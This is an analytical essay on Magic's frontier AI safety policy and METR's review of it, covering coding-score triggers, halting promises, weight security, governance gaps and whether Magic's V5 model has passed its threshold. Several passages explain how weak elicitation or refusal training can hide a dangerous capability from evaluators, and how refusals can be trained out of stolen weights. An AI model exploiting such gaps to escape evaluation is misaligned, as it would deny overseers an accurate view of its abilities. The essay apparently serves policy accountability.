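Magic would clearly break its promise if a model finished training at 54%, no evaluations existed, and the company began training a larger model the following week. A case where Magic has a good hacking test but no test for replication is harder to judge. Magic promised "a full system" of evaluations, so it should stop, but it only has to halt if it lacks "adequate" evaluations, and it decides what is adequate.

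Magic also sets no schedule for repeating the evaluations, even though a finished model can still improve. Naver, a South Korean developer, aims to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements to a model.

### What a halt would stop

Halting would be expensive. If each of the 8,000 chips Magic had in 2024 cost $2 an hour, leaving them idle would waste about $384,000 a day, or $11.5 million a month. Magic could use some of them for other work, but it would still have a strong reason to declare its evaluations ready. The promise still has some value, because expecting this expense gives Magic a reason to prepare the tests early.

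The halt ends when the evaluations are ready, even if Magic has not yet run them on the model. A separate promise covers bad results. If the risk in any domain passes a "red-line", Magic will take safety measures, which can include delaying or pausing development until it has mitigated or contained the dangerous capability. In the passages METR quotes, Magic doesn't say where the red line is, so it may be the same as the capability levels or higher. Magic would also have to decide when it had reached "the worst case".

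Neither promise clearly stops Magic from using a model it already has. While the engineers design the evaluations, the 54% model could keep writing code for the company's next training method. Magic could say this isn't model development, although it is the kind of work that might produce a more dangerous model.

Under Google DeepMind's policy, when a model reaches one of the company's levels for AI research, the company must review the safety argument before using the model on a large scale internally. OpenAI's policy covers some AI agents that the company uses only internally. Magic commits to little on internal use, given that its main ambition is to have models do its own research. It says only that automated detection of misuse "may also apply" inside the company.

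### Protecting the weights

Magic promises to make its model weights "extremely difficult" to steal, first for criminals and other non-state attackers and eventually for governments. It also promises to restrict which of its staff can access the weights, the code and the systems it uses for training.

Magic bases these measures on a report by RAND, an American research organisation, about securing model weights. The report describes numbered levels of security. The third should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and the fourth should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Magic aims first for roughly the third level. Google DeepMind recommends a numbered security level for most of its capability levels, which makes its plan easier to check. It recommends only the second level for a model that helps with cyberattacks, and the fourth for a model that can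 automate the work of its AI researchers, though it adds that the whole field would have to adopt the fourth level together.

The timing is a bigger problem than the vagueness. Magic will introduce these measures "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in the risk domains, but by then the weights will already exist. If a model finished training in March, a test in April showed that it could find zero-days cheaply, and the new security was ready in July, a thief would have had four months to copy the weights from a less protected system, and Magic could not get them back.

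METR's template for pre-frontier developers avoids this by having the developer adopt its security and safety measures before its models develop hazardous capabilities. Magic could have done the same by tying weight security to the coding threshold. If the model turned out to be harmless, some months of strict security would have slowed down a small team but done no lasting damage.

### Limiting misuse after release

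If an evaluation finds a dangerous capability, Magic must have safeguards meant to disable it in place before making the model available for "wide use". Magic doesn't define wide use, so it could perhaps offer the model to ten selected companies without these safeguards.

The policy gives two examples of safety measures, refusal training and output monitoring. It says Magic "will" train its models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, such as a request to write a program that exploits a security flaw. It says only that Magic "may" use classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's answers and flag dangerous ones. But the policy introduces both as measures Magic "might employ", so even the refusal training is not quite a promise.

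It is also hard to decide which requests a coding model should refuse. A programmer who asks for an exploit may be a criminal, or she may want to check whether her own company's software is vulnerable. Refusing all such requests would make the model less useful to defenders, but it would be easy to fool if it accepted every plausible explanation. Magic would need rules for these cases but has not published any.

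### Who watches over the policy

The board of directors is the main internal check. Each quarter, Magic must report to the board on its coding scores and its progress in implementing the policy. The progress updates are useful because they are required before any model passes the threshold, so the directors should find out if, for example, the evaluations are a year behind schedule.

Magic doesn't say what the directors must do with this information. In the passages METR quotes, the directors approve changes to the threshold and benchmarks, but Magic doesn't say who decides whether the evaluations are adequate, whether a halt can end or whether a model is safe to release. By contrast, OpenAI gives the final decision to its chief executive or a person he designates, and Cohere gives it to its chief scientist. Naming someone doesn't guarantee good decisions, but it makes clear who made them.

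Outside advisers have a weaker role. They have no veto over changes to the threshold, and Magic doesn't promise to publish what they say.

Anthropic went further in the version of its policy that METR quotes. It designated an officer for the policy, let staff report violations anonymously, and planned an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Most developers are closer to Magic than to Anthropic on this. Stelling and colleagues found that, of the twelve companies they assessed, only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in detail, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

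The amendment rule has a gap too. The sentence about board approval covers "such a change" and comes right after Magic says it may raise the threshold or modify the benchmarks, so it doesn't clearly cover changes to the rest of the policy. Read literally, the rule would let Magic's management weaken the halting promise or rewrite the level for cyberoffence without asking the board. Magic probably didn't intend this, and one more sentence would fix it.

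Magic also does not promise to review its policy regularly, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon say they will review theirs at least once a year. Magic says it will publish its full set of safeguards, but the passages METR quotes contain no promise to publish Magic's evaluation results.

### Why METR credits Magic with seven elements out of nine

METR checked the twelve policies for nine common elements:

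| Element | Policies that have it, out of twelve | Magic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
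| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | Yes |

Magic has seven of the nine. Six companies have all nine and Amazon has eight, so Magic ranks eighth, ahead of xAI, Naver, Nvidia and Cohere, which is respectable for such a small company. METR had credited Magic with the same seven in March 2025.

The score shows which subjects a company has addressed, but it is a poor measure of how well the company addressed them. Magic gets the same credit for its two possible safeguards as Anthropic gets for seven criteria that its safeguards had to meet.

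It is odd that Magic gets no credit for halting deployment, because it sets conditions for deployment, such as having safeguards in place before it makes a dangerous model widely available. METR itself mentioned one of these conditions in its August 2024 footnote.

METR defines the element as a commitment to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate safeguards are in place. Magic's conditions seem to meet that definition. METR credits Naver with the element for writing that it should deploy AI systems only if its safeguards have proven effective, which is very close to what Magic wrote.

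METR may have been looking for an explicit statement that the company will stop. Magic makes such a statement about development, but it phrases its deployment promises as steps it will take before deploying, and METR lists them under the timing of evaluations and under safeguards. Or METR may have missed the connection, as it warns in a footnote that it may have overlooked relevant elements.

So Magic deserves at least partial credit here, but it makes no specific promise to take down a model that is already public, even if a user discovers a dangerous capability a month after release. Anthropic, in the version of its policy that METR quotes, said it would withdraw a public model and replace it with a less capable one if it couldn't protect the original adequately.

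### How a weak test could miss the danger

As METR points out, Magic also doesn't promise full elicitation. This could undermine the security measures and deployment safeguards that follow the trigger, because they depend on Magic noticing that a model is dangerous.

In an invented hacking test, a model must break into a practice server. The tester describes the server in a short prompt and asks for a program that will get in. The model writes one program per attempt and can't run any of them. Each contains a small mistake, such as a wrong file path, so the model fails all 20 attempts. The tester concludes that the model can't hack.

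A second tester gives the same model a command line, so it can run its program, read the error message, correct the path and try again. It gets into the server on 11 of 20 attempts. The model's weights are identical in both tests. The first tester's mistake was to test the model without a tool that a real attacker would certainly give it.

Refusal training can hide a capability in a similar way. If Magic trains a model to refuse hacking requests and then tests its hacking ability, the model may refuse the test too and score zero. It would still have the skill, and someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals with a little more training. METR describes fixing this by fine-tuning a copy of the model not to refuse and testing that copy.

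There is a good reason for Magic to promise thorough elicitation in advance. Thorough elicitation takes time, and under Magic's policy a weak result saves the company money by avoiding both the safeguards and a possible pause. Magic might do it without a promise, since its engineers build coding models and know how much tools help them.

### Should Magic have written more in 2024?

In its policy, Magic mainly promises to write a fuller one. METR still quoted that promise in December 2025, so Magic had apparently not published the fuller policy by then.

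There is a serious case for waiting, because both the threats and the tests change quickly. In August 2024, METR wrote that language models were not substantially more helpful with biological weapons than a search engine. Seven months later, METR's next edition dropped that comparison and cited OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If Magic had written a detailed biology test in mid-2024, it might have had to replace the test before having a model worth testing, which would have been a real waste for a small company.

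Larger developers also leave gaps. OpenAI has not specified the safeguards for its highest capability levels, but it promises to halt development of any model that reaches one of those levels until it has. Magic's halt works in much the same way, because any delay in writing its evaluations holds up its own development. Magic's policy is weaker on safeguards, because the company only has to plan them before continuing substantial development.

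Waiting to develop safeguards leaves outsiders with little to examine until a dangerous model may already exist, a problem Stelling and colleagues find across the industry. They accept that promising to develop safeguards later may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but they point out that nobody outside the company can then assess the safeguards before the risks appear. They also want companies to specify safeguards in advance because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly.

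Magic says its models will refuse "robustly", which gives critics no specific standard to dispute. xAI, by contrast, says it will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in its internal benchmark. A critic can object that one in 20 is too many, or that the questions are too easy to recognise.

Waiting also postpones the hardest decisions until the pressure to release a model is greatest. Magic's staff would have to decide how difficult to make the tests while already knowing roughly how well their own model would do.

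Magic could have avoided much of this without writing a full set of tests in 2024. It could have published one provisional test for each danger, stated which result would count as dangerous, and replaced each test when a better one became available. Experts could have criticised the drafts for free, and Magic would have had tests ready when a model scored 51%.

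## Is a coding score a good warning of these dangers?

A coding score has been a fairly good early warning of these dangers in general-purpose models. It is less reliable for specialised models like Magic's, and it is a poor guide to biological dangers in any model.

In the passages METR quotes, Magic doesn't explain why it chose a coding score. Its reasoning was probably something like this:

1. Magic trains its models to write code, and coding tests are cheap and run automatically.
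2. A model that gets better at coding has usually become more capable in general.
3. As models become more capable in general, they also get better at dangerous tasks.
4. No model becomes dangerous while its coding score is still below 50%.

If all of this is true, Magic can safely wait until a model scores 50% before running expensive tests. Even if danger rises with coding ability, waiting could be unsafe because Magic may have set the threshold too high.

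Karnofsky's standard is that any model that can pass the hard test should also pass the simpler one. Contest problems meet this standard for AI research, since a model that can replace a leading machine-learning researcher can surely solve them. They probably meet it for cyberattacks too. They don't meet it for biological weapons, because a model could talk somebody through growing a virus without being able to write code.

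### Do coding skill and general ability rise together?

Models that score higher on coding tests mostly score higher on other tests too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. At 0.68, if one model beats another at coding, it will also beat it on a test of something else roughly three times out of four.

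These figures probably make coding look like a better guide than it is. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. Similarly, a school that tested all its pupils from six to sixteen would find that the fast runners were also the good spellers, because older children are better at both, even if running speed did little to predict spelling within a single class. Magic needs to know what it can infer from a coding score about one new model among others of about the same age.

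*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores among models from the same period could be explained by a single overall grade. It used four benchmarks (one of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of coding). The grade explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length. The paper also found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, an older coding test, and scores on a hard test of general knowledge.

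Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. The correlation may also be near zero because the best models had little room left to differ on HumanEval, where GPT-4o already scored 91% in 2024. Still, a coding score seems to be a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than it was when Magic chose its trigger.

The reason scores rise together matters a great deal for Magic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. One deep ability may underlie all the scores, so that a developer who improves it raises every score. Or the abilities may be separate, and scores rise together only because big developers work on all of them at once. The benchmark data look much the same under both explanations.

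The post's author leans slightly towards the view that the abilities are separate. After he removed the general component from the scores, he found a weaker pattern in which some models were good at carrying out tasks with tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of those models came from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. He admits this is not strong evidence.

If the abilities are separate, a developer that works on only one will get only that one. Magic wants to sell its models to programmers, so it has far less reason than OpenAI or Google to make them good at everything. Its models could therefore become excellent at coding without becoming much more capable in other areas.

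### Do dangerous abilities follow?

The evidence here is thinner. METR's template for pre-frontier developers lists a few scores for comparison. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, GPT-4o scored 57.4%, the more capable o1-preview scored 73.1%, and human experts scored 79%. On BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory protocols, GPT-4o scored 20%, o1 scored 33%, and the average expert scored 38.4%. These models got better at biology as they got better in general.

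The link with coding ability is less clear for hacking. On eyeballvul, a test of finding security flaws in real codebases, Claude 3 Opus scored 14.1% and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.1%. The one-point gap is too small to show that the newer model was worse, but it was apparently no better at finding these flaws, even though it was among the best coding models of its day.

### Was 50% early enough?

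A coding score seems to be a good warning for the general-purpose models of 2024. In August 2024, when the best public models scored close to 50% on LiveCodeBench, METR reviewed what models could do in Magic's four domains. The models made limited progress on tests of autonomous replication, had an "emerging ability" to exploit flaws in websites and open-source software, and added little on biological weapons. These abilities were well short of the levels in Magic's policy.

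Scores have since risen a lot. AGI Clock (2026), a website that tracks AI benchmarks, listed a top LiveCodeBench score of 91.6% in June 2026 and a human expert score of 78%. The site took its figures from another tracker, and scores on problems from different periods aren't strictly comparable. But even if the true figure were ten points lower, the best model would be more than 30 points above Magic's threshold.

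Frontier models may already have reached at least one of Magic's examples for cyberoffence, a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days. If they have, general-purpose models became dangerous in Magic's sense somewhere between coding scores of 50% and about 92%. A developer of such models that began preparing at 50% would have had some time to finish.

Magic can't be sure that its own models would follow the same path, because it trains them differently.

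### Contest problems are short

Contest problems are short and always have a solution. An attacker has to work out what software the target runs, try several ways in, recover from failures and stay unnoticed for days or weeks. A research project can take months and still fail.

METR compares models' performance on tasks like these by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on contest programming, contest mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser. Horizons have since grown a good deal, but METR (2026) reported that they still differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

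Magic's replication level depends on some of these slower skills. To operate on its own, a model has to rent servers, open accounts and move money, and much of that probably requires using web pages. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other skills. If that gap persisted, a model could pass Magic's coding threshold long before it could operate on its own.

Scores also differ widely between programming benchmarks. In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR launched MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model works alone for up to several weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch, sometimes one with tens of thousands of lines. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best model scored 56%, when the best LiveCodeBench score was above 90%.

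A model that can't solve a one-hour problem is unlikely to manage a one-month attack, so a test made of short problems will usually lead Magic to start its evaluations too early. For an early warning, that is mostly better than starting them too late.

The exception is a model that is especially good at long tasks, which is the kind Magic wants to build. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Steinberger described reliability on long tasks as possibly "the last big problem" in AI research. A model trained for it might be able to search millions of lines of code for a security flaw but be only average at the clever tricks that win programming contests, so it could become dangerous with a coding score of 40%.

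### Biology, leaks and practice

Models learn biology and coding from different material. METR's template includes reference scores for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o scored 39.0% on it, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model made for reasoning problems such as mathematics and programming, scored 7.6%.

A small coding model from Magic could likewise pass 50% and know almost nothing about viruses. Magic would then have to prepare a biology test that the model was bound to fail, which would waste some effort but do no harm. It would be worse if a model knew a great deal about biology but had a coding score of 45%, because it would get no biology test. That is unlikely as long as Magic trains mainly on code, but a company that wants to automate research may decide to add textbooks and scientific papers.

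Leaked test problems are less worrying than they may seem. If any get past LiveCodeBench's date check, they raise the score and Magic tests for dangerous capabilities too soon, which costs money but puts nobody in danger. The harm would come later, if engineers who had seen one false alarm dismissed a genuine score of 53% as another leak.

Practice can raise the score in much the same way. METR notes that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve their models' results. A model trained on thousands of contest problems could pass 50% with little improvement in anything else. If a company instead trained its model only on repairs to large programs, the contest score would lag behind the model's real ability and the warning would come late.

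### Skilled, or ahead of everybody else?

In June 2024, a model that solved 50% of the problems was about level with the best public models. By June 2026, that score still marked the same absolute level of skill, but it put a model more than 40 points behind the leader, according to AGI Clock's figures.

If the trigger exists to catch abilities that no public model has yet, 50% is now much too low. It would require full testing of a model that offers criminals nothing they can't get elsewhere. Magic's separate promise about models that beat the coding frontier suits this purpose better, because that threshold rises as the best models improve.

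A model can still help a criminal even if more capable models exist. The leading developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also monitor how people use them, so those models don't give everyone all of their abilities. An attacker they refuse to help might do quite well with a weaker model that has no safeguards. Magic's fixed score covers this case, which a promise that applied only to frontier models would miss.

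The fixed score is worth keeping, although its function has changed. Only the best models had reached it in 2024, but now it is closer to a rule that Magic must have its tests ready as soon as it has a competent coding model.

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, instead starts with benchmarks relevant to each dangerous capability, according to its policy as quoted by METR. If its model scores lower than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitively below the danger level, G42 presumes its own model is below that level too. If the benchmarks can't rule out the capability, it does more thorough tests.

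Comparing a model with one known to be harmless is better than comparing it with the frontier, because a model can trail a dangerous leading model and still be dangerous. A model that trails a harmless one is probably harmless too. The method only works if somebody has tested the other model properly, and it would fail for a specialised model if the benchmarks missed its specialty.

### How METR's template would handle the same model

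METR wrote its template after Magic's policy. The template cites a Karnofsky paper from December 2024, so it dates from that month or later. A developer that follows it runs easy-to-run benchmarks of general ability and of three dangers: chemical and biological weapons, cyberoffence and automated AI research. The template lists LiveCodeBench only as a possible measure of AI research. The developer runs the full evaluations if a model reaches the limit on any one benchmark, or if it has had special training on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences, whatever its scores.

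Suppose Magic trains a model to review whole codebases, and it turns out to be very good at spotting security flaws. The model's scores and the limits below are invented, since METR leaves the limits blank, but the reference scores are METR's.

| Test | What it measures | Reference score | Invented limit | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 88.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 80% | 71% |
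| ProtocolQA | Laboratory procedures | 57.4% (GPT-4o) | 50% | 38% |
| eyeballvul | Finding security flaws | 13.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 10% | 17% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 48.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 40% | 37% |

A score of 37% is well below the 50% threshold in Magic's policy, so the policy doesn't yet require the evaluations. The promise about frontier coding models probably doesn't apply either. Magic could release the model without finding out whether it makes zero-days ten times cheaper to discover, unless one of its private benchmarks happened to detect that skill.

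Under METR's template, the 17% result on eyeballvul is enough to require Magic to run the full evaluations, with thorough elicitation. Before training a larger model, Magic would also have to write a safety case and have an outside party approve it. A safety case is an argument from evidence that the next model will not reach a dangerous level without the necessary safeguards. Magic would have to evaluate its models again at least every six months, and whenever it trained one with four times as much effective compute as the last model it evaluated.

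Suppose instead that Magic trains a model on contest problems and the model scores 62% on LiveCodeBench but stays under every other limit. Magic would run the full evaluations under either design, and they would probably find no dangerous capabilities. The template catches some dangerous models that Magic's trigger misses, but it doesn't avoid this false alarm.

Using several benchmarks would produce more false alarms than using one. The template names eight benchmarks as examples. If each had a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%. The real figure would be lower because scores tend to rise together, but it would still be higher than for a single test. False alarms would be a real burden for a company with a few dozen employees, though releasing a dangerous model untested would be worse.

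METR says in its draft template that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities. METR's *Published company policies* describes the draft as illustrative and not a recommendation.

The template's limits would also go out of date, just as Magic's 50% has. METR suggests setting them below the best scores of early 2024, and by 2026 most new general-purpose models would exceed at least one limit. A developer using the template today could choose higher limits, but it would first need evidence that models with those scores are still harmless. Magic would need the same evidence to raise its own threshold.

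## Has Magic passed its own threshold?

Magic has probably built a model that could pass its 50% threshold, but outsiders can't confirm it. Magic's *10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research post dated 8 September, describes the company's newest models without giving a LiveCodeBench score for any of them. It does report how well the models predict text and how well the newest one, V5, solves contest mathematics after a little extra training. Both results suggest that V5 would score above 50% on LiveCodeBench if Magic trained it on programming problems.

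### From V2 to V5

Magic's version numbers refer to successive methods of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The table gives the compute of each version's main run in units of 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion operations). The last column uses Magic's efficiency figures to convert this compute into the amount V5's method would need to train an equally good model.

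| Version | Date | Compute used | Efficiency compared with V2 | Compute V5's method would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | Late 2024 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.0014 |
| V3 | Early 2026 | 3.85 | 1.9 times | 0.015 |
| V4 | July 2026 | 1.91 | about 21 times | 0.08 |
| V5 | September 2026 | 1.63 | 505 times | 1.63 |

V3 used more than twice as much compute as V5, but V5's method could produce a model as good as V3 with about 1% of the compute of V5's largest run.

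Magic tests each proposed change by training three models of different sizes, the largest with a hundred times the compute of the smallest. It keeps the change if the trend across the three suggests it will help a large model. It tests the combined method every few weeks at a tenth of full scale and every few months at full scale. Magic says many ideas that improved tiny models did not improve large ones.

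### Matching DeepSeek for half a million dollars

The post's main claim is that V5's method can match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic estimates that a run that size costs roughly $500,000 on Nvidia's GB200 chips. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute, 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for about $4 million. These figures cover single runs and exclude the two years of research and failed attempts that preceded them.

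Magic compares the models by their bits-per-byte loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is one bit if the token that actually came next had a probability of one half, two bits if it had one quarter, and three if it had one eighth. The tester adds up the bits over the whole text and divides by its length in bytes. In program code, a byte is usually one character.

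Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. If one model treats an eight-character word as a single token and gives it a probability of one quarter, its loss is two bits. If another model splits the word in half and gives each half a probability of one half, its total loss is also two bits. The second model looks twice as good per token, but both predicted the word equally well, and both score 0.25 bits per byte.

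Magic didn't give the base models ordinary coding tests because it considers such tests unreliable for base models, which are very sensitive to the wording of a prompt. A base model may fail a problem only because the prompt's wording didn't lead it to attempt a solution. Measuring loss avoids this because the model doesn't have to produce an answer.

The test material came from three places:

- **Code:** Magic's own codebase and private codebases that it acquired from other startups.
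- **Research papers:** recent papers with few citations.
- **Mathematical reasoning:** step-by-step solutions to private problems. Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote the solutions, and Magic kept those with correct answers.

Magic took some care to avoid overlap between the test documents and V5's training data. It removed any test document that shared a run of 96 characters with the training data or was too similar to it overall. It also extracted the test documents with different software from what it used for training, because a model can learn the quirks of one program's output. Magic couldn't check what the other models had trained on, but any overlap there would have helped those models, not V5.

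The comparison covered four open-weight base models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The table shows Magic's results for the two strongest of these and for two sizes of V5.

| Test material | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | V5, medium run | V5, largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
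| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.406 | 0.407 | 0.383 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.678 | 0.619 | 0.647 | 0.587 |

The medium run equals DeepSeek's model on code, scores slightly worse on papers and beats it on mathematics, so "match" is a fair description. The largest run beats all four models on all three measures.

The figure of 50 times is much less certain than the losses. Ten times more compute lowered V5's loss on code only from 0.202 to 0.194, or about 4%, so a small error in a measured loss greatly changes the compute comparison. If DeepSeek's true loss on code were 0.198 instead of 0.202, V5's advantage would shrink from about 50 times to about 20.

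Magic had outside help with this risk. It first ran the other companies' models with two standard software packages on two kinds of chip, and found faults in some configurations. It then asked Fireworks, a company with its own software for running AI models, to confirm the results. Fireworks checked only the other companies' models. Magic reports no outside check of V5's scores, the test material or how much compute V5 used.

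Outsiders can't easily work out V5's compute either. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters a model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that is 6 × 48.9 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic publishes the parameter and token counts for the other models, but only the compute total for its own.

The post also compares V5 with models that are fairly easy to beat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their base models, so Magic couldn't test them. Magic says Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Magic's 31-fold advantage over Kimi K2 on code would then shrink to about 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark, which would still be remarkable for a company of its size.

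V5's advantage also varies by subject. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, V5's method is 120 times as efficient on computer science papers, 48 times on engineering, 29 times on physics and 21 times on mathematics. Magic measures 167 domains, including some it deliberately neglects, such as local news and sport. V5 therefore looks like a specialised model whose coding score could outpace its other abilities.

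### From predicting text to solving problems

A low loss shows that a model has learned a lot, but not that it can use what it has learned. To test whether V5 could, Magic briefly trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, allowing about 16,000 tokens of written reasoning per problem. Magic started from the base model, without first training it to imitate worked examples or another model's answers.

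Magic then tested V5 on 400 private contest problems, which it describes as harder than the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. V5 solved 72% with one attempt at each. In Magic's chart, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 100% and Claude 5.1 scores 98%. V5 is close to Kimi K3 (75%) and Grok 4.6 (71%), and ahead of the finished version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (65%). Magic presumes that these developers used orders of magnitude more computing power for reinforcement learning, so V5 might improve considerably with more training.

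The medium-sized V5 scored only 31% after the same kind of training. With ten times more pretraining compute, Magic's score rose to 72%. A test at the end of a training run would catch a jump like that late. This jump was in mathematics, and coding scores may rise more smoothly, but it makes the worry about Magic's timing less hypothetical.

The medium model also shows how much a score depends on later training. Its base was about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, yet DeepSeek's finished model scored more than twice as high. Nemotron 3 Ultra's base was better than DeepSeek's for mathematical reasoning, but the finished model scored 27%. Magic suspects Nvidia's later training was weaker. So a base model with a low loss could end up on either side of a threshold, depending on how well its developer trains it afterwards.

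On the 2026 AIME itself, V5 exceeded 90% pass@1. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solved every problem at least once. It reached this point after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. At the same price per operation, that would cost about $8,000, though reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently. Magic prefers to compare models on its private problems because it found that some other developers' models had seen AIME problems in training.

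### Would V5 score above 50%?

V5 would probably pass the threshold if Magic trained it on programming problems as it did on mathematics. Programming and mathematics contests call for similar skills, since both set short, self-contained puzzles and reward models that reason at length and notice their own mistakes. METR found that leading models could handle contest programming and contest mathematics tasks of broadly similar length. The threshold is also low by current standards, and V5 is competitive in mathematics with several well-known models of 2026.

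V5 also has a lower loss on unfamiliar code than any of the four open-weight base models, and Magic designed V5's training data for software engineering and AI research. It would be surprising if a model trained on that data became good at contest mathematics but stayed mediocre at contest programming.

It is harder to say how far above 50% V5 would be. One could look for models whose developers report both AIME and LiveCodeBench scores, and see what coding score usually goes with 90% on the AIME. That would give only a rough answer, for several reasons:

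- The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth more than three points, and some years are harder than others. A model's 90% on the 2024 contest may not equal V5's 90% on the 2026 one.
- If a model had seen AIME problems in training, its mathematics score would be too high for its real ability. Its coding score would then look low by comparison, and an estimate based on it would be too low for V5.
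- Most developers train their models on both mathematics and programming before publishing such scores. V5's extra training covered only mathematics.

The last of these matters most. An AIME answer is a whole number, which a model can sometimes reach by a method that works only for that one problem, while a LiveCodeBench program has to work on every hidden input. The V5 that Magic trained on mathematics might find the right idea but write a program that fails on an empty list. Such errors could keep its score below 50%, and a little practice might correct them.

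The V5 base model might score very low on LiveCodeBench without a carefully chosen prompt, and by Magic's own reasoning such a score wouldn't mean much. If Magic tested only the base model, it could record a low score for a model that would pass after one cheap training run.

V4 was probably not far behind. By Magic's efficiency figures, it was about as good as a V5 trained with half the compute of the medium run. The medium V5 scored 31% in mathematics, so V4 would probably have scored less after the same short training. The largest V5 is therefore the first Magic model with a strong public case for having passed the threshold, though V4 might also have passed it with thorough training.

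### What would count as a breach

Magic did nothing wrong under its policy merely by training V5. The policy lets the company train models freely until one of them passes. After that, Magic must have its dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards in the policy before "substantial" further development, as well as before public release. Four invented outcomes show where the line falls:

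- V5 scores 46% after training on programming problems. Magic can carry on, and has to measure again at the end of the next run.
- V5 scores 60%, and Magic adds the evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy before starting its next big project. It has kept its promise, even if it never publishes the score.
- V5 scores 60%, and Magic starts the next project with the evaluations unwritten. This is a breach. Keeping V5 private is no excuse, because the promise covers development too.
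- Magic never runs LiveCodeBench on V5. It has then broken its promise to run the coding benchmarks, and it can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know the score.

Outsiders can't tell which of these is closest to the truth. Magic writes that it "won't stop scaling there" and will now scale up reinforcement learning on long tasks. It also plans to improve pretraining further.

Scaling up reinforcement learning is surely substantial development, even if it uses much less compute than pretraining. For example, V5's mathematics training used 0.2% of the pretraining compute and took the model past 90% on the AIME. Training on long tasks could matter more for safety, because breaking into a network or running a research project takes many steps, and the model has to recover from its mistakes.

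Magic also wants its agents to keep learning after release through their long context. For example, an agent might keep notes on a customer's software for months and get steadily better at finding flaws in it. The agent's weights wouldn't change and no training run would end, so the coding trigger might never apply to the improvement.

### Two readings of Magic's conduct

A sympathetic reader could say that Magic has kept every promise that has come due. It has released no model. V5 was new in September, and the mathematics run was a brief check on the pretraining method, not an attempt to build a product. Magic promised to report scores to its directors, not to the public, so the directors may have received every score the policy requires. The evaluations may also exist in draft.

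METR's footnote of August 2024 mentions only Magic's promise about releasing frontier coding models. It is incomplete, because METR's later editions quote the policy's sentence about further development. If the release promise were the whole policy, this reader could find some support in it, because Magic would owe nothing until it released a model. Perhaps it would owe nothing even then, since V5 may not count as a frontier coding model. V5 trails GPT-6 Astra by 28 points in mathematics, and Magic has published nothing to suggest that it leads in coding.

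A hostile reader would say that Magic avoided its own trigger by publishing losses and mathematics scores but not the LiveCodeBench score that its policy names. The earlier, medium-sized V5 had a base about as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and with equally thorough training it might have passed 50% on LiveCodeBench. Magic instead went on to a run ten times larger. The policy that METR quoted in December 2025 still lacked the full evaluations, and nine months later Magic was still only planning an update.

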